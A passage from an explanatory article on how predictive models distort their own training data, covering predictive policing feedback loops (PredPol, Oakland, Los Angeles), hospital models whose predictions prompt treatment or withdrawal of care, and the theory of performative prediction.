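Enrolled patients get closer supervision, which may raise their costs even when they are no sicker. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a 75% chance of high costs if enrolled and a 49% chance if not, so the programme seems to make the patient much worse off. Applying the error-rate correction with separate rates for enrolled and unenrolled patients gives a 48% chance of high need if enrolled and 50% if not, so the programme may help slightly. Using a single pair of error rates for all patients would not show this.

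Guerdan and colleagues correct for all three problems at once. They train a separate model for each decision, here enrolment and no enrolment, using only the patients who received it. They change the loss function so that, on average, training on the proxy gives the same result as training on the target would. They also weight patients by the inverse probability of the decision they received, so that each model's training data represents the whole population.

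The second step requires the proxy's error rates under each decision. If these are unknown, the method can estimate them from two facts about the target. For example, a team might know that some patients certainly don't have the disease and that others certainly do. Any recorded cases in the first group must be false positives, and any unrecorded cases in the second must be false negatives. An outside estimate of how common the disease is can replace one of these facts.

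The researchers tested the method on simulated data in which they knew every true outcome. The models had to predict what would happen without an intervention. The table shows their accuracy with 60,000 cases, for different rates of false positives and false negatives in the proxy.

| Model | 0% false positives, 40% false negatives | 20% of each | 40% false positives, 0% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
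| Proxy, ignoring the decision | 54% | 55% | 47% |
| True outcome, ignoring the decision | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| Proxy, separate model for each decision | 51% | 75% | 62% |
| All three corrections, known error rates | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| All three corrections, estimated error rates | 69% | 67% | 65% |
| True outcome without the intervention | 77% | 77% | 77% |

Correcting only one problem often helped little. A model with perfect labels still reached only about 61%, because it mixed people who had received the intervention with people who had not. Separate models for each decision did well when the two error rates were equal, since equal errors don't change which side of 50% a risk falls on. They did much worse when the rates differed. The full method scored 5 to 10 percentage points lower when the error rates were estimated rather than known.

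Guerdan and colleagues also added errors to the outcomes recorded in a job-training experiment and in Oregon's lottery for public health insurance. When the error rates were known, their method estimated the programmes' effects about as well as a model trained on the original outcomes. The weights made no clear difference on these data, although they had helped in the simulation.

The method still assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. The researchers could ensure this in their tests by simulating the data or using randomised experiments. Ordinary hospital records may omit something that led a doctor to enrol a patient, and the weights would then fail for the same reason as in the example of the judge who noticed a relative in court.

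## Feedback when predictions decide where data are collected

In the bail data, judges decided whose outcomes became known. When police use a model to plan patrols, its predictions influence where officers look for crime, and what they find goes into the data for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol, from reported incidents, which come from the public, for example through emergency calls. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where patrols go.

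A change in police strategy can multiply the number of incidents discovered within a few years. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a study in which New York arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police began to pursue minor offences. Such arrests by the unit that patrols public housing rose from none to 3,769. A model trained on these records would have learned where the police had started looking.

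Whether the loop widens an existing gap in recorded crime depends on how the police use the predictions. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but the records contain 60 incidents from the first and 40 from the second, and one patrol in five finds an incident. If the next 100 patrols are divided in proportion to the records, the 60 sent to the first area find 12 incidents and the 40 sent to the second find 8. The records now contain 72 and 48 incidents. The first area's share is still 60%, but the new data seem to confirm that it has more crime. If all 100 patrols go to the area with more records, they find 20 incidents there and none in the other area, and the first area's share rises to 67%. PredPol's software worked more like the second case, because it marked a fixed number of places with the highest predicted crime.

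### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police department's records of drug crimes. For comparison, they estimated where the city's drug users lived by applying data from a 2011 national health survey to a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two clusters of neighbourhoods, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The residents of these neighbourhoods were largely non-white and had low incomes.

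The researchers produced predictions for every day of 2011 and counted how often the algorithm flagged each square on a grid of the city. It would have targeted Black residents for extra policing at about twice the rate for white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the rate for white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups. This part of the study involved no feedback, so the algorithm was reproducing a pattern already in the records.

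To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols find extra crime. Each day they added 20% to the number of crimes in the squares that the algorithm had flagged, and included the added crimes in the data for later predictions. Compared with a run without the additions, the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the flagged squares relative to the rest of the city. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real city.

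PredPol's defenders objected that the company did not forecast drug crime. Isaac replies that the study used drug crime because the health survey offered an independent measure of it. He also cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the software could predict. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* adds that the feedback result does not require accurate estimates of drug use, because finding extra crime in flagged squares raises later predictions there. This is true of the feedback loop, but the claim that the algorithm would have targeted the wrong neighbourhoods does depend on the estimates. The estimates place drug crimes where users live, which is more plausible for possession (about 65% of the recorded incidents) than for dealing.

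The study did not use predictions that PredPol had supplied to a police force (The Markup, 2021). Oakland's police turned the technology down, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, so no field data exist to check the simulation.

### An urn with one ball per record

Ensign and colleagues wanted to know where such a loop leads in the long run. They represented it as an urn, a standard device in probability theory, with one colour of ball for each of two areas:

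1. Start with one ball for each incident on record.
2. Draw a ball at random and send the day's patrol to the area of that colour.
3. Let the officer find an incident with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
4. Put the ball back. If the officer found an incident, add another ball of the same colour.
5. Repeat the next day.

Each colour's share of the balls is therefore the chance that the next patrol goes to the corresponding area. The researchers consider patrols correctly allocated when each area's share of patrols equals its share of crime. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go.

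If the two areas have equal crime rates, half the patrols should go to each. But in the urn, the long-run split is random and follows a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The shape of the distribution depends only on the starting numbers of balls.

| Starting records | Average long-run share of patrols in the first area | Range covering 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
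| 1 and 1 | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 30% to 86% |
| 609 and 379 | 62% | 59% to 65% |

If the urn starts with few records, the first chance discoveries largely determine the final split, but if it starts with many, the original split hardly changes, even though the true split is 50/50. The crime rate affects only how quickly the split stabilizes.

Unequal rates lead to a more extreme result. If a patrol finds an incident 10% of the time in the first area and 11% of the time in the second, the second area's share of patrols approaches 100% whatever the starting records. Each visit to the second area adds slightly more balls to the urn on average, which leads to more visits there and so to more balls. The area with more crime does get more patrols, but a correct split would send only 52% of them there.

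This result describes the limit, which the urn can take a very long time to approach. If each area starts with ten records and the numbers grow at their average pace, the second area needs about 13,400 days, or 37 years, to reach 60% of patrols. In that time, chance can easily move the split by another 10 percentage points in either direction. The process is faster if the system drops old records, because they no longer dilute the new ones. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, because PredPol trained only on recent data.

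These simulations used Lum and Isaac's data on the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 in one and 379 in the other. Estimated drug use amounted to 3.69 incidents per day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, so the first should get 3.69/(3.69 + 2.82) = 56.7% of patrols. When only discovered incidents were added to the urn, the share of patrols sent there converged to 100%.

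A second comparison, between the first area and one chosen at random, shows how unrepresentative the starting records were. The first area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random area, which had 7, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use (3.69 incidents per day compared with 2.36).

### Adding reports from the public

Police records usually contain reported incidents as well, and these arrive from both areas wherever the patrol goes. Ensign and colleagues add them to the urn with a weight of their own. If discovered and reported incidents each have a weight of one half, and x is the first area's share of patrols, the average number of balls added per day is:

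first area: 0.5 × 3.69 + 0.5 × 3.69 × x

second area: 0.5 × 2.82 + 0.5 × 2.82 × (1 − x)

The first term in each line comes from reports and the second from patrols. The split stops moving when the first area's share of the new balls equals x. Setting the two equal and simplifying gives:

0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0

x = (−5.64 + √(5.64² + 4 × 0.87 × 3.69)) / (2 × 0.87) = (−5.64 + 6.68) / 1.74 ≈ 0.599

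The general formula in the paper gives the same answer. With the equal mix, 59.9% of patrols go to the first area instead of the correct 56.7%. The error is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 43.3 points when the urn contains only discovered incidents. The starting records also stop affecting the allocation in the long run, because reports keep arriving from both areas.

The same calculation with other weights shows how much the result depends on the mix.

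| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols in the first area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 75% | 65.7% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

The error becomes large only when discovered incidents make up most of the data. Ensign and colleagues rightly emphasise that reports cannot remove the feedback entirely, but little of it remains when reported and discovered incidents are mixed equally. In their simulation, however, PredPol's own algorithm seemed to remain vulnerable to runaway feedback even with a large number of reported incidents.

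The mild result also assumes that people report crime at the true rate and that patrols don't affect how much they report. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which 10% more police officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% higher reporting rate for household thefts. An effect of that size would add only a little feedback. The type of crime matters more, because few people call the police about someone else's drug use, while victims of burglary often do. Models of drug crime are therefore closer to the bottom of the table and models of burglary closer to the top.

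### Weighting incidents by the chance of a patrol

If 90% of patrols go to one area, about 90% of the discovered incidents will come from there even when both areas have the same crime rate. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by drawing a second ball from the urn whenever the officer finds an incident, and adding the new ball only if the second draw has the other colour. The probability of adding a ball for an incident then equals the other area's share of patrols. Another method is to keep every incident but count each one as 1 divided by the probability that a patrol went to its area. This is the same inverse probability weighting that corrects for judges' release decisions.

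In this example, patrols find an incident on 20% of visits to either area.

| | First area | Second area |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols in 100 days | 90 | 10 |
| Incidents found | 18 | 2 |
| Chance of keeping each incident | 10% | 90% |
| Average number kept | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Weight if the analyst keeps them all | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| Weighted incidents | 20 | 20 |

Both versions recover the equal rates. The first discards more than 16 of the 20 incidents. The second uses them all, but each incident in the second area counts as ten, so the estimate is noisy. Ten visits there have an 11% chance of finding nothing, which would make the estimate for that area zero. Reported incidents need no correction because they don't depend on the draw.

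With the repair, the urn settled at the true split in simulations with discovered incidents alone and in those with discovered and reported incidents together. Ensign and colleagues also tested the repair on PredPol's algorithm, which they retrained every simulated day on the previous 180 days of Oakland data. They ran each one-year simulation 300 times. Without the repair, the share of patrols varied widely from run to run. With it, the share still fluctuated, but around the correct value. The repair only filters the incidents that go into the algorithm, so a police department could use it without access to a vendor's code.

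The department would have to know the probability that each area got a patrol. In the urn, this is the area's share of the balls, but police rarely assign real patrols by lottery. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied an American jurisdiction where PredPol marked the 24 boxes with the highest predicted risk in each district for every shift. Officers visited these boxes when they had time between calls, and the department kept no record of where they went.

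Every area also needs some chance of a visit. A box that never ranks in the top 24 may have no discovered incidents to weight, just as defendants whom judges never release have no outcomes to observe. To solve this, a department would have to send some patrols to areas chosen at random.

The repair also requires officers to find the same share of true crime in every area. Suppose drug use is equally common in two areas, but people in the first use drugs on the street and people in the second use them at home. A patrol finds an incident on 20% of visits to the first area and 10% of visits to the second. The repair would stop the first area from eventually getting all the patrols, but that area would still get two thirds of them instead of the correct half, because the repair doesn't correct for the difference in discovery rates.

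Unequal reporting by the public causes a similar error. Weighting the discovered incidents does not remove this error, so the department would also need separate estimates of the reporting rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail once reports and discoveries no longer reflect actual crime.

### The Los Angeles trial

The Los Angeles police tested PredPol's method in a randomised trial in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers got a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side, and were encouraged to patrol them when they had time. Either the algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random, drew the map. Officers did not know there were two kinds of map. Both kinds targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

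At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm was better.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, later compared arrests on the analysts' days with arrests on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and Mohler had also worked on the original trial, whose authors Jabri describes as affiliated with PredPol. Across whole divisions, the racial mix of arrests was about the same. In Southwest, for example, Black people made up 66% of arrests on the analysts' days and 67% on the algorithm's days. The total number of arrests in the divisions did not differ significantly either, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days.

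| Division | Arrests in the analysts' boxes | Arrests in the algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's boxes also had two to three times as many reported crimes. Arrests per reported crime fell in Foothill and did not change significantly elsewhere. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that these boxes had more arrests because the algorithm was better at finding places with crime. This explanation is reasonable, but if patrols also led to more incidents being recorded, arrests per reported crime would understate the increase in arrests per true crime.

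The finding about race is weaker inside the boxes than across whole divisions, because there were few arrests in the boxes. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests in the boxes was 70% with the analysts' maps and 76% with the algorithm's. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about −4 to 17 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no change or a substantial one. The trial did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest. It also compared the algorithm's choices of where to patrol with the analysts' choices, so it would not have detected a bias they shared.

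The trial provides little evidence about feedback loops. The algorithm's inputs were crimes reported mostly by the public, so the extra arrests did not go into later predictions. The algorithm's days and the analysts' days also alternated on the same streets, so if patrols had gradually distorted the crime records, both would have used the distorted records, and comparing their days could not have revealed the problem. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to the system they tested, and say that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or offences where officers have more discretion.

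### A natural experiment with a deployed system

Jabri studied a jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol routinely. In November 2019 the department added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes it used for daytime predictions, which changed the boxes officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background. Jabri could then compare the boxes officers received before the change with those they would have received afterward without it, adjusting for each place's crime history.

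| Recorded events per 1,000 boxes per shift | Estimated effect of sending the box to officers | Average in flagged boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | −2.9 | 9.3 |
| Calls about shots fired | +0.6 | 0.5 |
| Traffic incidents | +0.8 | 1.7 |

Serious crime fell by about 30%, with no sign that it had moved to the surrounding boxes. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from almost no reduction to 5.8 fewer crimes per 1,000 boxes. The increase in traffic incidents was significant only at the 10% level.

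These effects push later predictions in opposite directions. Calls about shots fired were one of the model's inputs, so an increase in them would make the software more likely to flag the same box again, as in the urn. A fall in robberies or car thefts would make it less likely to. The fall was larger than the rise, so if the model counted all its input crimes equally, the net effect in this jurisdiction was probably to make the software less likely to flag the same box again. Traffic incidents were not an input. If the department had included them, it would have added records that depend heavily on where officers are.

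In the urn model, patrols affect only which crimes enter the records, but Jabri's results suggest that patrols also prevent some crimes.

Jabri also found racial disparities in who was arrested. When officers received a box, arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell in and around it, but arrests of Black people did not fall proportionally. There was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose disproportionately. These findings are compatible with the Los Angeles result because Jabri compared places with and without directed patrols, while the trial compared two ways of directing them.

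The study, a draft from March 2023, measures the effect of sending officers a box for one shift. It does not follow the records through repeated retraining, so it provides evidence about individual steps in the feedback loop but not about its long-run result. Jabri also had no data on patrol locations and had to infer from calls about shots fired that officers were going to the boxes.

### What became of PredPol

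A prediction cannot affect the crime records if officers ignore it. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 of the company's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, all for places that police vehicles had not visited. Vehicles had passed through only 129 other predicted locations in that period, and officials said that even these visits were coincidental. The journalists asked 38 police departments for patrol data, and only Plainfield provided more than a day's worth. Without such data, nobody can measure a feedback loop or apply Ensign and colleagues' repair.

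Fewer than 100 of the Plainfield predictions, less than 0.5%, matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. For burglary, 0.1% did. The software made about 80 predictions a day for a town that never recorded more than 22 crimes in one day, so most were bound to fail. A low success rate alone does not show that the ranking was useless. In Jabri's data, flagged boxes had only 9.3 serious crimes per 1,000 shifts, but this was more than five times the average for all boxes in the sample. Still, an officer visiting one box in Plainfield could expect to find little. A captain there said the department rarely used the software, if at all, and dropped it for that reason.

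An earlier investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo found that the predictions disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 cities. Feedback could produce this pattern, but so could real differences in crime, or the higher reporting rates that a federal survey found among Black, Latino and lower-income victims.

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, was due to close at the end of 2023, though it had not publicly announced the end of its service. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to ResourceRouter, SoundThinking's own patrol software. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's code for predicting crime, but it had already bought another prediction system, HunchLab, in 2018.

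Software that directs patrols has outlasted PredPol. SoundThinking (2025) announced that the number of ResourceRouter customers had more than doubled in 2024, and attributed the growth to new features for officers in the field. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) describes the results of place-based prediction as mixed, but calls the approach promising if departments confirm that their tools work and add safeguards.

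Other systems predict which people to stop rather than where to patrol. According to a 404 Media investigation covered in September 2026 on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the units use what police find when searching these cars to choose the next drivers, their data will only include what was found in cars that police stopped.

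## Feedback when acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Patrols may prevent some crimes, but in medicine prevention is usually the purpose of the prediction. A hospital estimates who is likely to have a heart attack so it can treat those people first. If the treatment works, the records correctly show no heart attack, and a model retrained on those records estimates the risk that remains after treatment.

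*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts two hospital examples. A model's prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital is self-defeating if it leads staff to arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home. A prediction that a patient will die is self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment and the patient then dies.

### When treatment hides the risk

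Suppose 1,000 patients with the same inputs each have a 40% risk of a heart attack, and treatment halves that risk. The hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least 25% and retrains the model after each period on that period's records.

| Period | Score | Treatment | Heart attacks | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 | 40% |
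| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 20% |

Every version of the model matches its training data perfectly, yet 200 patients have avoidable heart attacks every other period. Training on all past data only delays the problem. If the data include one period from before the model existed, the average risk is 30% after one period of treatment, but after four periods it falls to 24% and treatment stops.

A retrained model would first underestimate the risk factors that doctors treat in response to its predictions. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of QRISK3, which scores the risk of blood clots using age, high blood pressure and other inputs. Doctors may respond to a high score by prescribing drugs that lower blood pressure. A model refitted to these patients' outcomes would underestimate the danger of high blood pressure.

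When a model's warnings prompt treatment, more effective treatment makes the model seem less accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patients stay stable, the warnings look like false alarms. The hospital may then stop using the model even though it was helping.

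*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) used 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate the effect of retraining. The researchers varied how well treatment worked and how often clinicians followed the model's advice. They set a mortality model's threshold to flag 90% of deaths, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it left unflagged. Specificity fell by between 9% and 39% after a single retraining.

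Another model in the same hospital can cause similar damage. In simulations, a mortality model lost 8% to 15% of specificity if developers built it after a kidney injury model had come into use. When the two models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These losses depend on the treatment effects assumed in the simulations, and a real hospital rarely knows its treatment effects in advance. No method of updating the models worked well in every scenario.

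### When withdrawing care confirms the prognosis

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the self-fulfilling loop with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. In their example, a hospital decides not to offer ECMO to anyone whose chance of survival, as predicted by a model, is below 10%. The model gives patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they go without ECMO and die. The retrained model then gives such patients a 0% chance. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's data will not show it.

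*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes self-fulfilling prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. A patient who dies after doctors withdraw life support might have died anyway. The death looks the same in the records either way, which makes it hard to learn whether the prognosis was right.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to judge what would have happened if care had continued. The study covered 2,391 patients at one centre who were unresponsive after resuscitation from cardiac arrest. For 1,431 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and unrecorded decisions may have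 limited their treatment too.

The researchers recruited 38 specialists from several countries and presented each case to three or four of them by video, with the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity. Each specialist independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Threshold for the chance of recovery | At least one expert put it at or above the threshold | All experts did |
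|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.8% of cases | 15.9% |
| 5% | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The experts thought that most of these patients had little chance of recovery. The 63.8% includes any case that the most optimistic expert gave a 1% chance. Still, it is unsafe to record all 1,431 deaths as proof that recovery was impossible. When life support was withdrawn for a poor neurological prognosis, the median time since cardiac arrest was 76 hours, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up.

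The experts' estimates may also be too low. The experts knew the patients had died, and those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than the others. All of them had trained in a field where doctors often withdraw care, so their judgement may reflect the same self-fulfilling pessimism that the study was meant to measure.

### Training a model on uncertain deaths

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* used these judgements to train and test models. Of its 2,497 patients, 1,068 had a usable outcome, and 726 of those recovered. If a developer records the other 1,429 as failures to recover, the recovery rate is 29%, and the model largely learns when doctors gave up. Leaving them out raises the rate to 68%, and the model then learns only from patients who had much better prospects than those left out.

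The researchers trained neural networks on the known outcomes. For some versions, they also gave extra weight to known poor outcomes and rewarded predictions close to the average expert estimate for patients whose outcomes were uncertain.

| Training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, uncertain patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
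| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

A developer who looked only at AUROC would see no difference between these models. The model trained on known outcomes gave the uncertain patients far higher chances of recovery than the experts did. The model closest to the experts also gave very low chances to patients who recovered, so its Brier score on known outcomes is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving everyone a 50% chance. We cannot tell from the data which model is best for the uncertain patients, because the experts' estimates are opinions about events that never happened.

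### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. To spare patients side effects, a hospital decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

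This example uses invented numbers for 100 patients of each type. Before the model is introduced, everyone gets radiotherapy. Afterwards, only patients with slow-growing tumours do.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, and the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A calibration check would show a problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. If the hospital responds by retraining the model, the predicted survival for these patients falls to 20%. The model is then calibrated again, so the check no longer shows evidence of harm.

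van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no input and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody.

| Prediction and new policy | Earlier policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a bad event, treat people at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Predict a bad event, treat people at high risk | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
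| Predict a good outcome, treat people with the best prospects | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Predict a good outcome, treat people with the best prospects | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. Few hospitals have treated everybody or nobody, so the table works better as a warning against reading AUROC on its own than as a diagnostic tool.

They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it did nothing useful, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. Useful and harmful models therefore both lose their calibration to observed outcomes.

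### Performative prediction and stable models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that affect their own data. In ordinary supervised learning, the data come from one fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using that model. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss ℓ on the data that the last model produced:

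θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ over D(θ(current))

A model is stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use returns the same model. Its predictions are then the best available for that data. The heart-attack example has no stable score, because a score of at least 25% leads to a risk of 20% and a lower score leads to a risk of 40%.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

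ε < γ/β

If the model's parameters move by some distance, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that distance, where ε is the sensitivity. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and a sharper curve means the best model shifts less when the data change. The constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

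Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its original value or less. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails.

Threshold decisions can violate the sensitivity assumption, because a tiny change in a score can switch treatment on or off. In the heart-attack example, this happens to all the patients at once. But if a population has many different scores, a small change in the model changes treatment only for people close to the threshold, so the response may be smooth enough for retraining to settle.

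### Why stable does not mean best

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Suppose the amount of treatment rises in proportion to the score and reaches the full amount at 60%. An accurate score for the untreated risk, 50%, leads to five sixths of full treatment and lowers the risk to 17%. Retraining on that outcome lowers the score to 17%, which leads to less treatment and a risk of 39%. With further retraining, the risk falls to 24%, rises to 34%, and eventually settles at 30%. The score is then stable and perfectly calibrated, but the patient's risk is higher than the 17% it would have been if the hospital had kept using the original score of 50%.

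Perdomo and colleagues use "optimal" for the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces, which can also differ from the stable model. In their example, an input X is either 1 or −1. The model predicts a probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so a higher prediction makes the event more likely. With squared loss, the stable and optimal values are:

stable: θ = μ/(1 − ε)

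optimal: θ = μ/(1 − 2ε)

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable model predicts 72.2% for people with X = 1, and the event happens 72.2% of the time. The optimal model predicts 75%, and the event happens 72.5% of the time. Overstating the probability lowers the loss because it pushes the true probability further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. If the event is default on a loan, the bank with the lowest prediction loss pushes risky borrowers slightly closer to default, so a low loss doesn't guarantee good results for the people concerned.

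The stable and optimal models are close together when the feedback is weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is an upper bound on how quickly the loss changes with the data.

### Retraining only on accepted cases

The theory assumes that the institution sees every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* examines the case where it sees only some of them, as a lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes.

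The paper gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. The input X is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model's predicted probability of repayment is σ(θX), where σ is the inverse logit function and θ ranges from 0 to B. Increasing θ raises the predicted probability for the 10% and lowers it for the 90%. The lender accepts people whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

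If the lender retrained on everyone's outcomes, it would choose θ = 0, which gives every applicant a 50% chance of repaying. But with any positive θ, the lender accepts only the 10% with X = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to B, the allowed value furthest from the correct value of 0. If B is 5, the model gives accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and rejected applicants a 0.7% chance. Its average log loss on accepted applicants is 0.007, which looks nearly perfect, but its loss on all applicants is 4.5, compared with 0.69 for θ = 0.

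Nobody in this example changes their behaviour in response to the model, so selection alone can lead retraining to the wrong model. The example depends on a deliberately crude model, and one that could give both groups high scores would not have to trade one group off against the other. But the example still shows that the convergence theorem does not rule out this error when labels are selective.

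The proposed remedy uses accepted applicants with similar inputs to set a range for each rejected applicant's probability of repayment, then trains on a worst-case loss over that range. For example, if 70% of accepted applicants with a certain credit score repay, and the probability can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of credit score, then between 55% and 85% of rejected applicants one unit away would repay.

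In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds, this method came closer to the stable model than the alternatives tested. The loss barely changed when the assumed rate of change was off by up to 50%. The researchers prove that the method stays within a certain distance of the stable model, but not that it converges. A lender cannot learn the rate of change from accepted applicants alone, so in one version of the experiment the researchers estimated it from a small group accepted at random.

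### Recording every score and action

A team that plans to retrain a model should start a log before the model goes into use. For each case, the log should record the score, the model version, the time, whether anyone saw the score, what action followed and when the outcome became known. Without these entries, nobody can tell whether a patient stayed well because the risk was low or because of treatment.

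Keeping the log takes staff time and storage. The action is the hardest part to record, because a doctor who sees a high score may examine the patient more often without entering a new treatment. Staff may object that the log monitors their work, and patients may object that it spreads sensitive information. The team can reduce both problems by limiting who sees the log and barring its use for judging individual staff. A jump in the treatment rate at the model's threshold is an early sign of a loop. It shows that people act on the scores, but not that their actions change outcomes.

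Recording treatments does not make the untreated patients a fair comparison group, since staff usually leave people untreated because their scores are low or because they seem safe for reasons missing from the file. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that even when treatments are recorded, it is hard to determine how much the score contributed to a decision.

### Predicting the risk under a stated action

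The model should instead predict a patient's risk under each action the hospital could take. In the heart-attack example, it would estimate a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it. If the hospital then treats everyone for a while, retraining updates only the second estimate, so the hospital still has a reason to treat.

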